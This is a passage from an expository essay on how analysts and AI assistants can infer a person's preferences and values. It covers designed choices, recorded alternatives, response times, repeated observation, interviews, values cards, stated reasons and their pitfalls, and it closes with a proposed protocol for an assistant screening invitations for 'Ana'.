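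The researchers also compared methods on a larger maze task, giving each one 50 walks and then testing it on mazes it had not seen. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance, the score was 71 with deliberately chosen mazes, 53 with random mazes, and 52 with a single maze. More walks in the single maze made little difference. On two of three simulated robots, though, random choice did about as well as deliberate choice. On the third, copying the expert beat every method that inferred rewards, presumably because the changes hardly affected the best way to move.

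Sometimes a person's environment changes without an experiment. If the bus company added a late service halfway through Ana's two-year log, the log already covers two sets of conditions. Larger changes are harder to interpret. A move to another city changes the streets she uses, the prices she pays and her friends at once, and she may have moved because her aims had changed.

### Choices designed to separate motives

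A game is easier to control than daily life. Ana's gifts to charity might come from concern for other people or from discomfort at having more than they do. A common experiment asks people to divide a fixed sum with a stranger, but it can't separate these motives, because giving away a euro both helps the stranger and narrows the gap. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used a game in which the payoffs vary independently. A player chooses between two options, each giving 1 to 5 points to her and 1 to 5 to someone else. That makes 5⁴, or 625, possible games. Here are three of them.

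| Option A | Option B | What choosing A suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for her, 5 for the other | 3 for each | She wants the other player to do well, even if it leaves her behind |
| 4 for her, 1 for the other | 5 for her, 1 for the other | She will pay to narrow the gap, though this helps nobody |
| 5 for her, 4 for the other | 1 for her, 2 for the other | Very little, since generous, selfish and competitive players would all choose A |

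Stanley and colleagues first tested their method on simulated players whose motives they had set themselves. After 24 random games, the inferred weight on the other player's points correlated at 0.89 with the true weight, or about 0.8 for the players who chose most erratically. This is impressive for 24 choices, but the simulation favoured the method because the players followed the same kind of formula it assumed, and their true weights ranged from strong ill will to caring as much about the other player as about themselves. Real people will be harder to rank if their weights vary less.

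Nobody knows the true weights that real people put on their own and others' points, so the researchers compared 526 formulas for describing them and selected one with seven parameters. According to this formula, most people put some weight on a stranger's points but about nine times as much on their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, although the participants who predicted others' choices expected the reverse.

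The game deliberately leaves out reputation, social norms and the chance to return a favour. Stanley and colleagues argue that the basic factors in it, such as one's own gain and the gap between two people, are present in any social situation, from leaving a tip to splitting an inheritance. Even if so, people may weigh them differently in different situations. Ana might refuse to share her points with an anonymous stranger but lend a colleague a month's rent. Research on risk is discouraging here, since people's choices in laboratory tasks had almost no correlation with the risks they reported taking in life. A proper test would compare the weights from the game with what the same people later give, lend and refuse.

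### Recording what surrounded the choice

An analyst can also learn more from ordinary choices by recording which alternatives were available, because a log that omits limits on the options can make them look like preferences. Ana ordered noodles on 75 nights out of 100, which gave noodles a score 1.1 higher than pizza. Suppose the pizzeria was closed on 50 of those nights, and she ordered noodles on all of them. On the other 50 nights she ordered each dish 25 times, so she showed no preference when she had a choice.

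The psychological features of the situation are harder to record. Rauthmann and Sherman (2016), in *Situation Change*, describe a person who walks home from the gym thinking about what to cook. He passes through three places, but for him the situation hasn't changed.

They also had participants wear small video cameras, and people in the laboratory later rated the situations from the footage. These raters agreed on when one situation ended and the next began. Cameras could therefore help supply some of the DIAMONDS features that phones miss, such as adversity. But outside observers can recover only the part of a situation's meaning that most people would see. They might hear a manager praise Ana's report and not realise that she took it as sarcasm.

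### Timing the decision

Even when we know every option a person had, noise in their choices can hide which option they prefer on average. Suppose noodles and pizza are always available, and Ana orders noodles on 60 nights and pizza on 40. If she prefers noodles by 1 unit on each of the 60 nights and pizza by 3 units on each of the 40, her average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours pizza even though she orders noodles more often. Analysts usually rule this out by assuming that the noise is symmetrical, but they can't test that assumption with choices alone.

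Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can often settle the question. They rely on the finding that people decide faster when the options are further apart, which psychologists have observed in tasks as different as comparing numbers and picking favourite colours. If Ana orders pizza only on nights when she wants it much more than the alternative, she should order it quickly. Slow orders would count against that explanation.

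Let p be the share of her orders that are noodles, and let F(t) be the share of orders of one kind that she places within t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she likes noodles at least as much as pizza, whatever the shape of the noise, if at every time t

F(t) for pizza ≤ p/(1 − p) × F(t) for noodles

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p simplifies the condition. She must have placed at least as many noodle orders as pizza orders within every time limit.

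| Orders placed within | Noodles (first case) | Pizza (first case) | Noodles (second case) | Pizza (second case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 seconds | 30 | 38 | 45 | 20 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In the second case, noodles lead at each limit. If they also lead at every limit in between, Ana prefers noodles or is indifferent. In the first case, the condition fails and the method gives no answer.

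If the analyst assumes symmetrical noise, response times can also help predict choices that Ana has never faced. If she picks noodles over soup at once but hesitates before picking pizza over soup, she probably likes noodles more than pizza. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested a precise form of this reasoning on choices between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices in two datasets, compared with at most 60% and 59% for the standard methods they tried. An earlier test on snacks reached 81%. The advantage disappeared when they made a stronger assumption to predict how often people would choose each option. The new choices came from the same experiment, so the method was tested on new pairs of options but not in new situations.

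Timing could even help with the comparison between Ana and Boris, who both stay in 73% of the time although he may care ten times as much and choose ten times as carelessly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard psychological model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold b, and the person then chooses. If the better option is worth v more than the other, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)). Choices therefore reveal only the product bv, which is the same for both of them. But the model also implies an average decision time of

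(b/v) × tanh(bv)

Boris's v is ten times Ana's and his b is a tenth of hers, so he would decide a hundred times faster. This comparison works only if the evidence in their minds is equally noisy. Echenique and colleagues use the same model to estimate a crowd's average preference from one timed choice by each anonymous person, assuming that everyone has the same threshold. They note that the standard datasets of human preferences used to train chatbots don't yet include response times.

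Timing is most useful when preferences are strong. If one option is worth 7 more than another, and β is 1, a person picks the worse one about once in 1,100 choices, so it takes a very long record to tell a difference of 7 from one of 9. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that, for a common class of reward functions, the errors of conventional methods grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. But decision times keep getting shorter as the preference gets stronger. In some cases they may be enough on their own. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) asked people to choose between money now and money later, and used response times alone to estimate how much they discounted the future. The results were nearly identical to those based on the choices.

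However, people also act quickly out of habit or impulse. Ana reaches for the remote without pausing, and a method that treats speed as strength of preference would overestimate how much she likes television. The time between an app's timestamps also includes any time she spends reading the menu or answering the door. The successful tests were experiments in which people faced the same choices repeatedly and researchers timed them reliably.

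### Observing the same situation again

Repetition separates a lasting response to a situation from the accidents of one occasion. In the survey data that researchers used to test personas, 54.8% of the variance in people's differences from the average answer was stable and specific to the question, and 38.8% was noise. Once we subtract a person's general tendency to answer high or low, what remains is her lasting response to that question plus noise. As with averages of acts, averaging n answers to the same question divides only the variance of the noise by n, so the reliability of the average is

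54.8 / (54.8 + 38.8/n)

One answer gives 54.8/93.6, or 0.59, and three give 54.8/67.7, or 0.81.

These figures come from survey answers, and single acts are likely to be much noisier. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that people's own ways of responding to situations account for 15% of the variance in single acts, lasting differences between people account for another 15%, and accidents account for the remaining 70%.

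| Observations of the same situation | Reliability, survey answers | Reliability, single acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

On these assumptions, 20 observations of an act provide as much information as three survey answers. Many logs contain 20 entries for Ana's commute, but few contain 20 occasions when a friend asked her for money.

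Repeating observations does not help a forecaster predict behaviour in situations that nobody has observed. The forecaster then has only the person's general tendency, which made up 6.4 of the 61.2 points of stable variance in the survey data, or about a tenth. If a researcher can collect only 30 survey answers from Ana, asking 30 questions once gives a reliability of 0.59 on each. Asking ten questions three times gives 0.81 on those ten, but leaves the researcher with only Ana's general tendency for the other 20. Unless a few situations matter far more than the rest, it is better to observe many different ones, and then repeat those where a mistake would be serious.

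### Consent and privacy

Experiments on someone's life require their consent. Ana might happily accept free taxis, but to learn how she behaves when criticised or short of money, a researcher would have to criticise her or make her poorer. Consent also affects the evidence, because people who know that someone is studying their evenings may spend them differently. A company can avoid this by changing its app without telling users about the test, but then they can't refuse.

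Richer records can be more intrusive than an ordinary log. A camera on Ana's jacket also films her friends and colleagues, who may not have agreed to it. Response times can be intrusive too. Echenique and colleagues point out that response times cost almost nothing to collect and that their method doesn't need to identify anyone, but a model of Ana needs response times that are linked to her. These might reveal to her employer's software that she nearly accepted another job before turning it down, which she may want to keep private.

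An analyst can limit the intrusion by first deciding what the data are for. The worst-case error that Lazzati and Metelli recommend reporting depends on the use, so the same record may be good enough for suggesting a restaurant but far too limited for declining invitations on Ana's behalf. Some of the missing evidence can come from bus timetables, menus and opening hours, which would show an analyst many of the options she had without recording more of her behaviour.

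## What can only the person supply?

Suppose the free taxis show that Ana stays at home to protect her sleep. An analyst could then predict her evenings in another city without knowing whether she is content to live this way. She may think early nights are worth the company she misses, or she may wish she worried less about being tired. Every evening in the log is consistent with both attitudes, because the log shows her tendency to protect her sleep but not her judgement of that tendency.

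Some acts suggest whether a person endorses their own habits. If Ana sets her television to switch off at eleven, she is probably trying to stop herself from watching later. But her sister may have set the timer, and people regret many habits that they never try to change. Other people can give Ana facts and time to think, but only she can say what she then endorses.

### Asking about the right thing

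Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 invented cases for some groups to judge, asked others yes-or-no questions, and asked others open questions. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely each person was to say yes. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

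Questioning improved the predictions on all three subjects, though for email addresses only the invented cases gave a statistically clear gain. It led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs did in six of ten comparisons, and people generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. With 20 to 30 people in each group, many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

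A longer interview with newer models gave worse results on a harder task. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults spent about an hour answering an AI interviewer's ten questions about different sides of their lives, plus a few follow-ups based on their answers. They also answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

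| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, knowing nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5, with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5, with the whole interview | 40.0% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Tailored follow-ups helped no more than four fixed ones. Another model reviewed 453 of the wrong predictions and found that 85% of the time, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. With the same transcripts, though, the model identified Myers-Briggs personality type within two guesses for 54% of people, up from 33% without them.

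The most likely reason for the contrast is that Li and colleagues' model asked about the topic it later had to make predictions about, while the interviewer asked about people's lives in general. An hour of Ana's stories may show that she is conscientious but not whether she would report a friend who cheats.

### What people attend to when they choose

Many people answer with slogans when asked about their values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* presents a method for getting past these slogans. It defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the intimacy reflects something she cares about beyond choosing a restaurant.

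The method has five steps:

1. The participant picks one of three hard questions that someone might put to a chatbot, such as how to get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and says what the chatbot should consider.
2. GPT-4 asks what she pays attention to when she makes similar choices. If she replies with a slogan, it may ask what good thing the slogan protects, when she has lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so.
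3. GPT-4 leaves out criteria that are only means to an end and writes the rest on a "values card", which she edits until she is satisfied.
4. She reads three stories, also by GPT-4, in which an imaginary person moves from one participant's value to another's, and judges whether that person became wiser.
5. Where a majority sees a gain in wisdom, the researchers draw an arrow from the old card to the new one. The cards and arrows form a "moral graph", in which a card ranks high if many arrows lead to it, directly or through other cards.

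The cards are much more specific than single words like "honesty". Two people can both value honesty, but one may attend to doubts about her evidence and the other to phrases that a listener could misread.

In a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics, 97% arrived at a card. They included people who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The median participant took 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own card had a fair place in the graph.

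These results are about endorsement, which can't be obtained from a log. But people can easily approve of a well-written card, and the trial didn't check whether participants later used the criteria on their cards to make choices. The judgements of wisdom are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain. Participants were also about as likely to call a card wise for their chosen question when it came from a different question (38.3%) as when it came from the same one (38.2%). The researchers think this suggests that the cards apply widely, though some may just be appealing enough to seem wise for any question.

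The graph is meant to guide a chatbot that serves a whole population, so Ana's assistant would mainly need her card. A card that read "moments when nobody needs an answer from me" would be a better guide than the word "quiet" to whether she would take a lodger.

### Choices with reasons attached

Analysts can also start from a choice and ask for the reason. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a consultation in which residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 explained at least one allocation in writing. The researchers tried to estimate how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, protecting the landscape, and letting residents decide for themselves.

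The method that uses choices alone credits each value with all the points a resident gives to the policies it is relevant to. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it ranked first for every resident, however they divided their points. The combined method corrects this by also using residents' written reasons. If a resident backs a policy and mentions only the landscape, cost-effectiveness gets no credit from that policy.

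Two evaluators then read residents' choices and reasons and judged which of two values each resident put first. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did almost as well. But the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and since they had read the reasons, they were likely to favour methods that used reasons. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right, though Liscio and colleagues say asking them would be the best test.

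They also tried to save effort by first checking the reasons of people whose choices and explanations disagreed most. In a simulation with the existing data, this worked no better than picking people at random.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer a person's priorities from behaviour after experts have shown what each value means. The experts compare routes on one value at a time, such as sustainability. A program learns from these comparisons how to score any route on that value, then estimates from a driver's journeys how much weight she gives to each value. The researchers simulated both the experts and the drivers, so they knew the true weights.

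| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inferred weight | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The program reproduced her routes exactly but inferred a concern for sustainability that she didn't have, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. A real driver could have corrected this by saying whether she would take a slower road to burn less fuel. An earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), tried a related method on real travel decisions, but nobody knows the true weights that real travellers give to their values.

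### Thin preferences and vague values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a deeper reason for asking the person. A preference for staying in only ranks one option above another. Words such as "restful", "lonely" and "selfish" express what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and judge something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by each of these concepts, weighs the evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then acts.

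Keeping the stages separate allows for cases where weighing the options produces no ranking. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a richer country without political freedom may rank neither above the other, yet not find them equally good. Giving each option a single score would rule this out, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal. This way of building models has been proposed but not tested. The proposal acknowledges that decisions alone may reveal too little about a person's concepts, and suggests that language models could contribute what they have learned about how people use evaluative words.

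One reply is that stated values are vague until choices test them. Ana and Boris may both say that family comes first, but Ana would lend a brother a month's rent and Boris would not. People can misstate even simple rules. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". I would not expect people to be more exact about values such as loyalty.

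A statement of values narrows down what matters to someone, but we need her choices to learn how much of one thing she would give up for another.

### Why answers can mislead

People are often wrong about why they chose something. In their 1977 review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why anyone would act that way.

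This is a serious problem for methods that rely on stated reasons, such as Liscio and colleagues'. It is less serious for questions about endorsement. Ana may be wrong about why she watches television until one in the morning and still be right that she would rather not.

People also describe themselves as they would like to be. In 1993 the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared polls with counts of churchgoers in parts of the United States, and concluded that attendance was about half of what people reported. Questions about values invite similar exaggeration, because values are by definition things people think worth having.

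A person may sometimes have no settled preference to report. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as a near-certain chance of winning $4 and a one-in-three chance of winning $16. Many chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 73% of participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. People seem to focus more on the chance of winning when they choose a bet, and more on the size of the prize when they price it. Later researchers concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

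A conversation can also shift the values people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value, while others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who talked to the chatbot then put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

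Li and colleagues found no sign that their questioning changed people's judgements, but they looked at specific cases, such as stolen bread, rather than general priorities. Some effects last longer than the one Rahman and colleagues measured. They cite a 30-minute exercise that was designed to change people's values and still had detectable effects four weeks later.

### If asking partly creates the value

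An answer that Ana forms during the conversation is closer to a decision than to a report of a view she already held. It can't show what her past evenings were for, because she may not have held the view at the time. But it can still become one of her values. Someone who first considers whether she wants children because a friend asks may reach a view that she keeps for life, and that view is still her own even though the friend's question prompted it.

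Ana's view is stable if it stays the same when someone words the question differently, when a few weeks have passed, and when acting on it means giving something up. If her answer changes with the wording, her assistant should record that she is undecided and ask again when a decision depends on her answer.

Whoever writes the questions also gains some power over the answers. A company that sells concert tickets could ask Ana what she misses by staying at home, while a television service could ask what she enjoys about it. Each might get sincere answers that serve its own interests.

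### What friends can see

Friends can correct some of a person's mistakes about herself. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of themselves, and ratings of them by friends and strangers, with their results on tests and laboratory tasks. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, but friends judged their intelligence and creativity better. All three kinds of rater judged talkativeness about equally well. Vazire's explanation for the differences is that friends can't see feelings directly, while people find it hard to be objective about qualities they badly want to have.

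She studied traits and abilities, so applying the result to values requires a further assumption. A friend may well notice that Ana is less generous than she believes, or that she comes home cheerful from parties she had dreaded. The friend can't decide for Ana whether she should want more parties, but can give her something to consider before she decides.

### A protocol for Ana

Suppose Ana's assistant has to decide which invitations to show her. The evenings at home recorded in her log could reflect a love of quiet or a need for sleep, and the assistant starts by treating these explanations as equally likely.

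It then asks Ana, "If you could sleep late the next day, would you want to go out?" The two readings predict different answers. Suppose 80% of people who stay in for sleep would say yes, and so would 30% of those who stay in for quiet, perhaps because they like to seem sociable. If Ana says yes, the chance that sleep is the reason rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%.

Next, the assistant checks her answer against how often she goes out on evenings before days off, when she can go out and still wake rested. As in the earlier example, someone who loves quiet would go out on 27% of such evenings, and someone protecting her sleep would go out on 50%.

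| Evidence so far | Chance that sleep is the reason |
|---|---|
| The log | 50% |
| Ana says she would go out | 73% |
| She then goes out on three of five free evenings | 89% |
| Or she goes out on only one of the five | 52% |

In the last row, her choices have almost cancelled out her answer. The calculation assumes that answering doesn't affect what she does later. But she might go out to keep her word, so the assistant should wait some weeks before giving much weight to her choices.

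Even the 89% figure concerns only why she stays in. The assistant still has to show her relevant facts, such as how often she has seen her friends this year, and then ask whether she wants her evenings to go on like this. It should ask again later in different words.

Finally, the assistant shows Ana its conclusions and lets her change them. A profile can convince people without being very accurate, as in Yun and colleagues' study, so Ana should see two rival summaries without knowing which one the assistant ranks higher. She might settle on "Turn down late invitations on work nights, but always show me the ones before a day off".

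Researchers have tested parts of this protocol, but none of the studies described here tests the whole.

| Step | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Find rival readings in the log | Which explanation models favour when two fit an invented user's choices | Whether models can list the right explanations for a real person's log |
| Ask a question that separates them | Whether short questioning improves predictions on a narrow subject | Whether questions drawn from a person's own log do better |
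| Check the answer against later choices | Ways of picking informative situations, mostly in simulations | Whether such checks catch mistaken answers in daily life |
| Ask whether she stands by the tendency | Whether people feel that a values card expresses what they care about | Whether they still agree weeks later and act on it |
| Let her correct the result | Which of two profiles people prefer | Whether their corrections lead to better decisions on their behalf |

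If Ana says she would like to go out more but stays at home on all five free evenings, the assistant can't tell whether she misjudged herself, gave the answer she thought sounded better, or kept to an old habit she would like to break. It can show her the five evenings and ask. Until she answers, it should keep showing her the invitations.
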